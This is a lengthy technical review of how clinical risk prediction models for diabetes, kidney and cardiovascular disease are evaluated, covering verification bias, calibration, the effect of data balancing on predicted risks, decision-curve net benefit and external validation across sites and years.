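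A large dataset does not correct for counting people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) trained models on 15,685 people and counted them as cases if they had a diagnosis, took diabetes drugs or had a raised blood test result. It then tested the models on nearly 1.29 million people, but counted them as cases only if they reported a diagnosis. Flagging someone with undiagnosed diabetes therefore counted as a false alarm, and missing them counted as a correct result.

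One response is to train the model with diagnosed patients as cases and everyone else as unlabelled rather than healthy, as *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* does. This may help a model find undiagnosed patients, but measuring its recall among them still requires establishing who has the disease.

### Known cases and undiagnosed cases

A model may catch most people with diagnosed disease but a smaller share of those with undiagnosed disease, whom screening is meant to find. Smith and colleagues could compare the two groups because their survey included blood tests and blood pressure readings. For diabetes, recall was 68% among all cases and 64% among undiagnosed ones. For hypertension, the figures were 62% and 50%.

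The overall figures include the undiagnosed cases, which hides part of the difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed people. Given the prevalences Smith and colleagues report, recall for diagnosed hypertension must have been about 68%, about 18 points higher than for undiagnosed hypertension. The undiagnosed group may have had milder disease, and some may not have had lasting hypertension at all, since the survey counted anyone with a reading of at least 130/80.

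Severity matters in other diseases too. *Leveraging electronic health record data for endometriosis research* notes that endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, is often diagnosed late. Diagnosed patients may therefore have more severe disease, which makes their records a poor basis for studying early detection.

Early disease can be hard to detect even with correct labels. Liu and colleagues' model classified only 59% of people correctly when separating undiagnosed diabetes, prediabetes and normal blood sugar. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) found that both conventional models and newer neural networks had trouble distinguishing prediabetes from diabetes and normal blood sugar. The paper attributes much of this difficulty to overlap between the groups, which a more complex model would not remove.

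### How selective testing distorts recall

Verification bias arises when a person's chance of having the confirmatory test depends on the model's result and researchers do not account for this. Suppose doctors test all 3,275 flagged people in the population of 10,000, but only one in five of the 6,725 unflagged people. They find all 425 cases among the flagged people but only 15 of the 75 among the unflagged, leaving 60 undiagnosed.

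| How the study counts people | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the test | 85% | 70% |
| The study leaves out untested people | 97% | 32% |
| The study counts untested people as healthy | 97% | 70% |

Recall rises to 97% because the study counts only 15 of the 75 missed cases. The last row is especially misleading because its specificity looks normal. The 60 uncounted cases barely change specificity when there are thousands of healthy people.

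*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewing charts is expensive, so researchers often check every flagged patient but few or none of the others.

Tang and colleagues propose checking every flagged patient and a random sample of the others, then scaling up the missed cases found in the sample. In simulations, this was much less biased than analysing only the reviewed patients. The formula for recall is

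recall = *a* / (*a* + *c* × *N* / *m*)

*a* is the number of cases among flagged people, *N* is the number of unflagged people, *m* is how many of them the researchers test, and *c* is how many cases they find. In the example, each of the 15 cases found among unflagged people represents five, so the estimated recall is 425 / (425 + 75) = 85%. The 95% interval is still wide after testing 1,345 unflagged people, from about 78% to 90%, because so few of them have the disease.

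Random selection is essential. If doctors instead tested the 1,345 people who seemed most unwell, they might find 45 of the 75 cases. Multiplying by five would then suggest 225 missed cases and a recall of only 65%. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the untested people's disease status as missing data. Statistical corrections are simplest when recorded information explains who was tested, and much less certain when the choice also depended on unrecorded signs of disease.

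The same weighting lowers the recall of FIND-AF 2.0, which was 90% in a study that deliberately over-recruited people above the threshold. If only a tenth of people were above the threshold, as in the population the tool was designed for, and the detection rates stayed the same, recall would be about 47%. This estimate is very uncertain because only five of the cases were below the threshold, and the volunteers may not have been typical of the population.

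## Are the predicted risks accurate enough to act on?

A programme that flags the top tenth of its population needs only a correct ranking, but a doctor who tells a patient that his risk is 0.8%, or who offers a test to everyone above a certain risk, also needs the predicted risk to be accurate. In FIND-AF 2.0, everyone below the threshold had a predicted risk under 0.53%, but 0.55% of the people in this group who recorded their heart rhythm at home had atrial fibrillation. Those five cases are too few to show that the model underestimated risk, but it may well have, because it was trained on recorded diagnoses, which omit silent cases.

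### Reading a calibration plot

To draw a calibration plot, researchers sort the test patients by predicted risk and divide them into perhaps ten equal groups. They then plot each group's observed rate of disease against its average predicted risk. If the predicted risks are accurate, the points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the predicted risks are too high and above it where they are too low.

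Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smooth curve instead of groups, because one group can contain people with very different predicted risks. Both methods need many cases. Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200, and a test set with 60 cases would average only six in each of ten groups.

Two numbers summarise much of the plot. Both come from a regression on log odds, where logit(*r*) = ln[*r* / (1 − *r*)]:

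logit(observed risk) = *a* + logit(predicted risk)

logit(observed risk) = *a*′ + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is *a* in the first equation and should be 0. The calibration slope is *b* in the second and should be 1.

| Result | What is wrong with the predicted risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept below 0 | Too high on average | At −1, a predicted 20% means about 8% |
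| Intercept above 0 | Too low on average | At +1, a predicted 20% means about 40% |
| Slope below 1 | Too extreme | At 0.5, a predicted 20% means about 10%, and a predicted 1% about 2% |
| Slope above 1 | Too close to the average | At 1.5, a predicted 20% means about 35%, and a predicted 1% about 0.4% |

The intercept examples assume a slope of 1, and the slope examples assume that a predicted risk of 5% is correct.

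Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model ADNEX on 894 women. The predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope was 0.93, so the predicted risks were too low on average but had about the right spread.

A slope below 1 in cross-validation usually means that the model has learned chance patterns in the training data (overfitting). The intercept is normally close to 0, because the training and test patients come from the same source. Good calibration in cross-validation is therefore only mildly reassuring, and a model can lose it in a new setting.

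A model can also have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 when its errors cancel out, for example if predicted risks are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. A calibration plot would show these errors. But even perfect calibration does not make a model useful. If 5% of a population has the disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish people who have the disease from those who don't.

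The plot also shows only averages. People with a predicted risk of 10% might include smokers whose risk is 15% and non-smokers whose risk is 5%. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically impossible to get the risk right for every combination of predictors.

### What single error scores miss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else. Lower scores are better, but the score depends heavily on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the people have the disease and 0.0475 when 5% do. For a rare disease, a score of 0.05 may therefore look excellent even when the model predicts no better than that. Dividing the score by that of a model that gives everyone the average risk makes it easier to interpret. The result still combines ranking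 and calibration, so it doesn't show which one needs improvement.

Expected calibration error is a summary of the grouped plot. Researchers divide the range of predicted risks into bins, find the gap between the observed rate and the average predicted risk in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |observed rateₖ − average predicted riskₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of people in bin *k*. With ten bins of equal width, most people in a screening programme may fall into the first, which covers risks from 0% to 10%. Suppose half the people in that bin have a predicted risk of 2% and an observed rate of 8%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 8% and an observed rate of 2%. The average predicted risk and the average observed rate are both 5%, so the bin's error is zero, although the model ranks the two halves in the wrong order. The measure also doesn't show whether predicted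 risks are too high or too low.

Some papers report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives a P value for the difference between predicted risks and observed event rates. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. The result depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the error, so the test can miss a serious error in a small study and flag a trivial one in a very large study.

### How balancing the data inflates risks

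Many studies report none of these measures. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that none of 71 studies of methods for data with a rare outcome reported calibration, and only two of 110 papers that applied SMOTE to a practical problem did. This gap is serious because these methods can greatly change predicted risks while hardly affecting AUROC.

When only 5% of people have a disease, for example, a threshold of 0.5 gives low recall, and researchers often respond by balancing the training data. They duplicate cases (random oversampling), discard non-cases (random undersampling) or create artificial cases with SMOTE. They can also leave the data unchanged and use class weights, which in this example would make an error on a case count 19 times as much as an error on a non-case during training.

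Random oversampling and undersampling have a predictable effect. Before balancing there are 19 non-cases for every case, and afterwards there is one. An accurate model of the balanced data therefore gives everyone odds of disease that are 19 times too high:

| Real risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

Everyone with a real risk above 5% now crosses the 50% threshold, and recall rises. Researchers could have flagged the same people without changing the data by lowering the threshold to 5%.

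van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared the two approaches in premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, about 20% of whom had cancer. A logistic regression trained on the original data had a recall of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share with cancer in the training data, gave similar results, with recall between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. The calibration intercept was close to 0 without balancing and between −1.3 and −1.5 with it.

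In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds more widely, using several kinds of model and ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They balanced the training data by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, but left the test patients in their natural mix. None of the three methods systematically improved AUROC, which typically changed by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

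One of the ten tasks was finding undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in US survey participants, 4% of whom had it. The results for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, were:

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Random oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| Random undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
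| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 | 0.82 |

With an intercept of −3.27, a predicted risk of 50% means a real risk of about 4%. The intercept is close to the expected value of −3.2, since balancing the classes at 4% prevalence multiplies the odds by 24, and −ln 24 is about −3.2. The oversampled model's Brier score was also far worse than the roughly 0.04 that a model would get by giving everyone a 4% risk. AUROC alone does not reveal these errors in predicted risk.

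The one clear gain in ranking came from undersampling in the model of low blood sugar in intensive care. AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Another comparison may not have been a fair test of balancing. The unbalanced model of cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes may have been trained with class weights, because its intercept was already −3.30, roughly what full balancing would produce at that prevalence.

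### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Andersen and colleagues did not study recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks after training. The simplest version undoes the effect of balancing the data. If researchers trained the model on equal numbers of people with and without the disease, they multiply each person's predicted odds by the real odds of disease in the population. At 5% prevalence those odds are 1/19, so a predicted 50% becomes 5%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested a correction of this kind and found that it generally improved the predictions.

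Other methods learn the adjustment from patients not used in training. Platt scaling fits an intercept and a slope, as in the second calibration equation. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried both after SMOTE. The study used five public datasets and two tree-based methods, random forests and gradient boosting, and found a much smaller cost from SMOTE than from undersampling:

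| Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Liu concludes that SMOTE's gains in ranking typically outweigh the small loss of calibration, and that one recalibration step corrects that loss. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. Recalibration more than halved the calibration error, but it also erased the gain in AUROC, partly because it required setting aside 30% of the training data. Models trained on the original data might have improved just as much, but Liu did not recalibrate them, so the study leaves open whether SMOTE was worth using.

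SMOTE may also do more harm in screening than it did in these five datasets. In four of them, the rarer outcome made up 24% to 35% of the records, so balancing would multiply the odds by about 2 or 3 instead of 19. The fifth had only 34 cases. The random forests also used fully grown trees, whose final branches usually contain only cases or only non-cases. Duplicating or reweighting records does not change such a branch's prediction, which probably explains why class weights had so little effect. In a logistic regression, weighting cases 19 times as heavily would inflate risks about as much as duplicating them.

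Recalibration looked less reliable in simulations by Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), reported in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. The simulations covered six kinds of algorithm and 18 settings, with 2,000 datasets in each setting. In every setting, models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration did not always remove the difference.

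The two studies recalibrated in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept. This corrects risks that are too high on average but leaves the slope unchanged, and SMOTE and oversampling had often made the slope worse. Platt scaling corrects the slope too. Liu also found that the simple correction for prevalence did not help after SMOTE: the error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. This is probably because SMOTE's artificial cases have different combinations of traits from real ones, so SMOTE changes more than the proportion of cases.

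Balancing does not always do harm. Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Calibration was worse after oversampling in nine, no worse in four and mixed in one. Carriero and colleagues found that balancing slightly improved ranking for random forests and support vector machines when cases were very rare. If balancing produces a real gain in AUROC on separate data, researchers could reasonably use it and then recalibrate the model. For most screening models, training on the original data and lowering the threshold is simpler and avoids having to correct miscalibration caused by balancing. Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline, researchers who balance the data should explain why and how, and report any recalibration.

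### From accurate risks to net benefit

One model can rank patients better while another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinic cannot tell from either result which model would lead to better decisions, because that depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

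Net benefit includes those harms by asking at what risk, *p*, a test or treatment becomes worthwhile. Let *B* be the benefit of testing someone who has the disease, compared with missing them, and let *H* be the harm of testing someone who does not. For a person with risk *p*, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

*pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, so *H* / *B* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 5%, he would be treating it as 19 times as harmful. The threshold for a blood test is usually lower than for a biopsy because a blood test does less harm.

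Weighting false positives by this ratio gives

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *n* is the number of people screened. Among the 10,000 adults of the previous section, the model flagged 425 people with the disease and 2,850 without it. At *p* = 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one case found, so the 2,850 false alarms cancel out 150 cases. That leaves 275 per 10,000, or a net benefit of 0.0275. The programme does as much good as one that found 275 cases without a single false alarm. The most any model could achieve here is 0.05, the prevalence.

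A model is worth using only if it does better than testing everyone and better than testing no one:

| Risk at which testing becomes worthwhile (*p*) | Test those the model flags | Test everyone | Test no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0396 | 0.0404 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0275 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.011 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.008 | −0.118 | 0 |

At 1%, an unnecessary test does so little harm that testing everyone is slightly better. At 15%, the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of the cases found.

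Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using the model is better than testing no one when the positive predictive value is higher than *p*, and better than testing everyone when the rate of disease among unflagged people is lower than *p*. In the example, the positive predictive value is 13% and the rate among unflagged people is 75 out of 6,725, or 1.1%. This rule for flagging people is therefore the best of the three options for any *p* between about 1.1% and 13%.

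### Moving the threshold with *p*

The table shows the net benefit of one fixed rule, which flags the same 3,275 people whatever the value of *p*. In a full decision curve, the threshold for flagging people changes with *p*. At *p* = 15%, the model would flag only people with a predicted risk of at least 15%. There would be fewer of them, and they would be more likely to have the disease, so the model could have a positive net benefit at 15% even though the fixed rule does not.

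This works only if the predicted risks are accurate. With good calibration, the rate of disease should be above *p* among flagged people and below it among the rest, so apart from chance, using the model is no worse than testing everyone or testing no one. If the predicted risks are too high, the programme will test people who should not be tested. For example, if balancing has multiplied the odds by 19, a programme that intends to test people with a risk above 15% will test people whose true risk is as low as 0.9%. In the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so referring no one would have been better than using them at those thresholds.

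Underestimating risk does more harm at low thresholds, because people who should have the test fall below the threshold. A model that underestimates risk can still be useful, however. ADNEX did so but had a higher net benefit than either alternative at every *p* from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians from several countries had considered reasonable. At 10%, using the model instead of performing extensive surgery on everyone avoided 296 unnecessary operations and missed 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, the net reduction is 116 unnecessary operations among 894 women.

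### Objections to decision curves

Much of the criticism concerns who sets *p*. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and the data can't show which is right. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if *p* does not reflect the real harms and benefits of a specific action. The usual reply is to agree on a plausible range with clinicians before looking at the results and to show the whole curve over it. If one model is best throughout the range, no exact figure is needed. If the curves cross, the best model depends on *p*, and the plot shows this. A screening programme still has to choose one threshold for its invitations, which will be too low for some people and too high for others.

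Critics also object that the formula leaves out true negatives and missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues answer that the weights already account for both. The harm of a false positive is how much worse off a healthy person is if flagged than if left alone, and the benefit of a true positive is how much better off a sick person is if found than if missed.

A more serious difficulty is that the net benefit formula omits the cost of obtaining the predictors, which a programme must do for everyone. The harm of a false positive can include the price of the confirmatory test, but the formula has no term for this earlier cost. The omission hardly matters if the model uses existing records, but it does if each person needs a blood test first. Dividing 1 by the net benefit gained over the best alternative gives the number of people the programme must score for each net case found. At *p* = 5% in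 the example, this is 1/0.0275, or about 36, so the programme can ask whether one net case justifies the cost of obtaining predictors for 36 people.

Net benefit is also a poor guide to workload. A second model that caught 350 cases with 1,425 false alarms would have the same net benefit at 5%, but would need 1,775 confirmatory tests instead of 3,275. A health service on a fixed budget should therefore also consider the number and cost of tests. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of men with suspected prostate cancer, reported the cost per net cancer detected alongside net benefit over a range of thresholds.

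The calculation assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the test. If the clinic can do only 1,000 tests and takes the flagged people in no particular order, net benefit at the 5% threshold falls from 0.0275 to about 0.008. Low attendance has a similar effect.

A model also scores worse on a decision curve for errors of scale that recalibration could fix. Expected cost avoids this. Researchers state how harmful each type of error is, then find the threshold that gives the least total harm in the data, even if it differs from the threshold those harms imply. For ADNEX, when a missed cancer was counted as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the best threshold was 6% instead of the implied 10%, as expected if the predicted risks are too low. Expected cost can show what a model could achieve, although choosing the threshold on the test patients again inflates the result.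 If a clinic intends to use the predicted risks without adjusting them, the decision curve is right to include errors of scale, because they would affect the clinic's decisions.

Experts also disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Hoessly recommends showing them, while Van Calster and colleagues exclude utility measures such as net benefit from their general advice to report intervals, because the question is under debate. The argument against intervals is that a clinic has to choose an option, and the one with the highest expected net benefit is the best choice even when its advantage could be due to chance. But the uncertainty still matters when deciding whether to collect more data first. If the example model's recall came from only 60 cases, its interval would be 74% to 92%, and that uncertainty alone would give a net benefit between 0.022 and 0.031 at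 *p* = 5%.

A related dispute is whether the Brier score can also measure clinical utility. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues that it cannot, and favors net benefit at the relevant thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) responds that the Brier score is an average of a form of net benefit over every possible ratio of harms. Averaging only over the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%, would answer the objection. The two positions are similar in that both require someone to decide which values of *p* are reasonable for the disease and the test in question.

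## Does the model still work in other places, later years and different groups?

A decision curve describes only the patients in the test data. Researchers need external validation to learn how a model performs when the patients, laboratories or questionnaires change.

### Later years, another hospital, another country

A random split tests the model on new people but keeps everything else the same, including the years covered, the way doctors code diagnoses and the wording of survey questions.

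Temporal validation tests a model on data from the same source but from later years. Even a hospital that built its own model needs this test, because it will use the model on patients who arrive after the training data end. The test can reveal the effects of new treatments, new coding rules or a revised questionnaire. For example, in the US telephone survey behind the heart attack models, two questions became optional for states in 2023, and 98.7% of that year's respondents lacked at least one item. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore tested models that used only questions asked in both years. AUROC changed by no more than 0.002, though one year is a short gap.

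Testing a model at another site exposes it to different patients, equipment and record-keeping. In *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026) took a model that recognises diabetes from chest X-rays and tested it at a Chicago medical centre. About 75% of the original patients were non-Hispanic White, compared with 14% in Chicago, and the Chicago patients lived in much more deprived areas. The AUROC was 0.84 in the original study and 0.79 among the 39,908 Chicago patients.

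Testing a model in another country usually changes more factors at once than other validation tests do, including disease rates, diet and the health system. Stable performance is therefore strong evidence that the model works in other settings, but the cause of a drop can be hard to identify.

Only results from the unchanged model count as external validation. Lagari and colleagues also trained a new model on 80% of the Chicago patients, combining the X-ray score with body mass index, age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation. It reached 0.808 on the other 20%, so that figure comes from internal validation at a new hospital.

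Reviews of diabetes research confirm that external validation is rare. *Type 2 Diabetes Prediction Model in China* (2025) found that only one of 20 studies combined internal and external validation. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) reviewed 26 studies, judged 12 to be at high risk of bias, and found little independent external validation.

### Why performance changes

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* shows several causes acting in one study. Its model uses eight items that need no blood test, such as age, body mass index and smoking. The researchers trained it on data from a US survey with in-person examinations, then applied it to a much larger telephone survey.

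| | Examination survey, cross-validated | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,685 | 1,285,783 |
| Prevalence | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| AUROC | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Recall | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Positive predictive value, as reported | 43.8% | 22.3% |

Lower prevalence explains much of the fall in positive predictive value. The reported 43.8% looks too high, because the recall, specificity and prevalence in the same column imply about 36%. The same calculation gives about 24% for the second column. If recall and specificity had not changed, the lower prevalence would have reduced the value from 36% to 28%, about two thirds of the drop from 36% to 24%.

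The two surveys also measured physical activity differently. In the examination survey 25% of people counted as active, and in the telephone survey 76% did. Americans' actual activity can't have differed that much, and the paper attributes the gap to measurement. Activity was the model's third most influential input, so many telephone respondents probably got lower scores than they would have in the examination survey. The definition of a case also changed, as described earlier.

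The recorded rate of a disease also differs between databases. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied one definition of dementia to people aged 55 to 84 in several databases. The share who developed it within five years ranged from 1.1% in a Korean hospital's records to 4.8% in US insurance claims. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how often people develop dementia, but some must come from who visits each place and what staff write down.

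Case mix affects AUROC, as the Chilean hypertension study showed for age. The telephone respondents had an average age of 55 instead of 49, and the diabetes model ranked older people less accurately. Its AUROC was 0.742 for ages 18 to 39, 0.728 for ages 40 to 59 and 0.607 for ages 60 and over. The paper calls this severe bias, but it could also mean that eight simple questions do not provide enough information to separate older people with diabetes from those without it. Either way, a programme might do better to offer a blood test to everyone aged 60 or over than to use this model to decide which of them to test.

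Missing inputs are the most practical obstacle. If a new site does not record one of the model's inputs, researchers have to estimate it or assume a value. In a study of cardiovascular risk described below, about 30% of patients had no recorded smoking status, and the researchers treated them all as non-smokers. Any smokers among them got a predicted risk that was too low. If every patient is given the same value for an input, that input cannot help rank them. In a logistic regression, the assumed value also shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount, so a badly chosen value makes all the predicted risks too high or too low.

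Hospital data tend to combine these difficulties. Hossain and colleagues tested CardioMeta on later survey participants and on hospital patients. Diabetes prevalence was 13.7% in the development data, 14.9% in the later survey and 31.8% in the hospital. The hospital patients were also older. They had more missing measurements because doctors order tests for particular reasons, while a survey measures every participant.

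### Five perfect kidney models in a new hospital

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) developed five models using data from 400 patients, 250 of them with chronic kidney disease, from a hospital in Vellore, India. This appears to be the same dataset that dozens of other kidney studies have used. All five models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 patients kept for testing. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about what guessing would achieve.

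Even in the Indian data, where the logistic regression had a perfect AUROC and so ranked every case above every non-case, its specificity at the default threshold was only 0.39. It flagged all 38 patients with kidney disease and 14 of the 23 without it. A higher threshold would have separated the two groups completely.

The Boston result is weak evidence about how kidney models perform in hospitals. The patients came from a small demonstration file that its publisher released for practice and teaching, and only 23 of them had kidney disease. With so few cases, an AUROC of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.64. Seven of the model's 24 inputs were missing for every patient, so Eniolade filled each one with a typical value from the Indian training data. For these reasons, Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in practice.

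The other figures suggest a more specific failure, in which the logistic regression gave nearly every patient a kidney disease risk close to 100%. Its expected calibration error was 0.761. A model that gave every patient a risk of 100% would have an error of 0.763, because 23.7% of them had the disease. The study also used each model to produce a list of plausible diagnoses for each patient. The logistic regression's list always contained exactly one diagnosis, which was right 23.7% of the time, as it would be if the diagnosis were kidney disease for all 97 patients.

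The difference in prevalence, which Eniolade names as the most direct cause, is too small to explain the error. If the models had given every Boston patient the average risk in the Indian data, 62.5%, the error would have been only about 0.39. The AUROC is also surprisingly low. Eniolade defined kidney disease in Boston with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and creatinine was also one of the inputs, so sorting patients by creatinine alone should have done far better than chance. A likely explanation is that some measurements had different meanings or units in the two files and pushed nearly every score to the maximum. Most pairs of patients would then be tied, and ties give an AUROC near 0.5.

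If so, the study is mainly a warning about transferring a model without checking its inputs. The Boston hospital would not have noticed the problem from the models' excellent results in India, but it would have noticed by counting how many patients each model flagged.

### Four survey rounds in Bangladesh

*Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (Fahim, Huq and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared ways of splitting data into training and test sets. It used household surveys from 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2022, covering 33,962 births. The models predicted death before the age of five, which occurred in 1,290 children, so the figures do not apply to chronic disease, but the question about splitting is the same. The researchers trained a neural network, boosted decision trees and a logistic regression on the same 26 inputs and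 changed only the training and test data.

| How the researchers split the data | Deaths in the test set | AUROC of the neural network | Deaths among the tenth at highest risk | Children followed up per death found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix all four rounds, test on a random fifth | 258 | 0.775 | 47% | 5.6 |
| Train on 2011 and 2014, test on 2022 | 355 | 0.730 | 43% | 7.6 |
| Use 2022 only, test on a random fifth | 71 | 0.669 | 30% | 11.0 |

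The three kinds of model had AUROCs within 0.015 of one another on any one split, but the neural network's AUROC varied by 0.106 between splits. A planner using the first row would expect to follow up 5.6 children for each death found, while one using the last row would expect to follow up about twice as many children per death.

Training on mixed rounds, which could let the model learn from later data, gave no clear advantage in predicting 2022. Fahim and colleagues compared the network trained on mixed rounds with the one trained on earlier rounds, using the 2022 children who were in both test sets, and found AUROCs within 0.006 of each other. The AUROC in the first row is higher mainly because its test set includes children from earlier rounds, whose deaths were easier to rank. Random splits within 2011 and 2014 gave AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.753.

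Chance may explain much of the low figure in the last row, because its test set is a random fifth of the 2022 children and includes only 71 deaths. On that fifth alone, the two networks' scores differed by only 0.011, so the network trained on earlier rounds also did worse there than its overall 0.730. Fahim and colleagues suggest that a smaller and narrower training sample lowered the score, but the small number of deaths in the test set is a simpler explanation.

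The test on 2022 is the most useful of the three for planning because it used the most recent data on children and included five times as many deaths as the split within 2022.

### Models whose ranking held up

Besides the FIND-AF 2.0 test, several other recent external tests are more encouraging, at least for ranking people by risk. *MERWACS* (Yoo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a kidney screening model developed from US survey data on people aged 50 and over. The model uses 12 items, such as age, blood pressure and medical history, to choose people for laboratory tests. The AUROC was 0.69 in 4,085 Americans kept out of training and 0.71 in 6,454 Koreans, even though the researchers had to estimate some inputs that the Korean survey lacked.

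The predicted risks did not transfer as well. By the study's definition, 35% of the Americans had reduced kidney function, compared with 17% of the Koreans. The model predicted lower risks for the Koreans because their traits differed, but its predictions were still too high on average (calibration intercept −0.44). When it predicted a risk of 35%, about the level at which it flags someone, the actual risk was about 26%. The calibration slope was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, so correcting the intercept would fix most of the problem.

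The mix of cases also differed between the two countries. A person counted as a case if their kidneys filtered blood unusually slowly for their age and sex, or if their urine contained too much of the protein albumin. Slow filtering alone accounted for 54% of the American cases and 28% of the Korean ones. Similar AUROCs can therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks.

*Multinational, Calibrated, Non-Laboratory Prevalent Disease Prediction and Survival Modeling* describes a US model for diabetes, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease that also needs no laboratory tests. Its developers trained it on survey data from 2011 to 2016 and tested it on 15,559 people from 2017 to 2020, with a C statistic between 0.80 and 0.90. They report that its ranking and calibration were little or no worse in a Korean population.

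The largest tests are of PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for predicting cardiovascular disease over ten years. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 members of a Californian health system, 31,556 of whom had a cardiovascular event. The equations ranked people by risk about equally well in each ethnic group. But the ratio of predicted to observed risk ranged from 0.84 in White adults to 1.39 in Korean adults. If those ratios held at every level of risk, a prediction of 7.5% would mean an actual risk of about 8.9% for a White patient and 5.4% for a Korean patient.

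A year earlier, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) reported excellent calibration in more than 361,000 patients, including Asian and Hispanic subgroups. That judgement relied on calibration slopes close to 1. A model can have such a slope and still predict risks that are too high or too low on average, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) compared PREVENT with an older American score, the pooled cohort equations (PCE), and a Chinese one in about 79,500 Chinese adults:

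| Model | C-index, women | C-index, men | Observed events per predicted event, women | Observed events per predicted event, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| China-PAR | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| PREVENT | 0.737 | 0.685 | 1.03 | 1.29 |

The three models have almost the same C-index, but their predicted risks differ greatly. The Chinese model was the least accurate for women, so a model from the same country is not always the safest choice.

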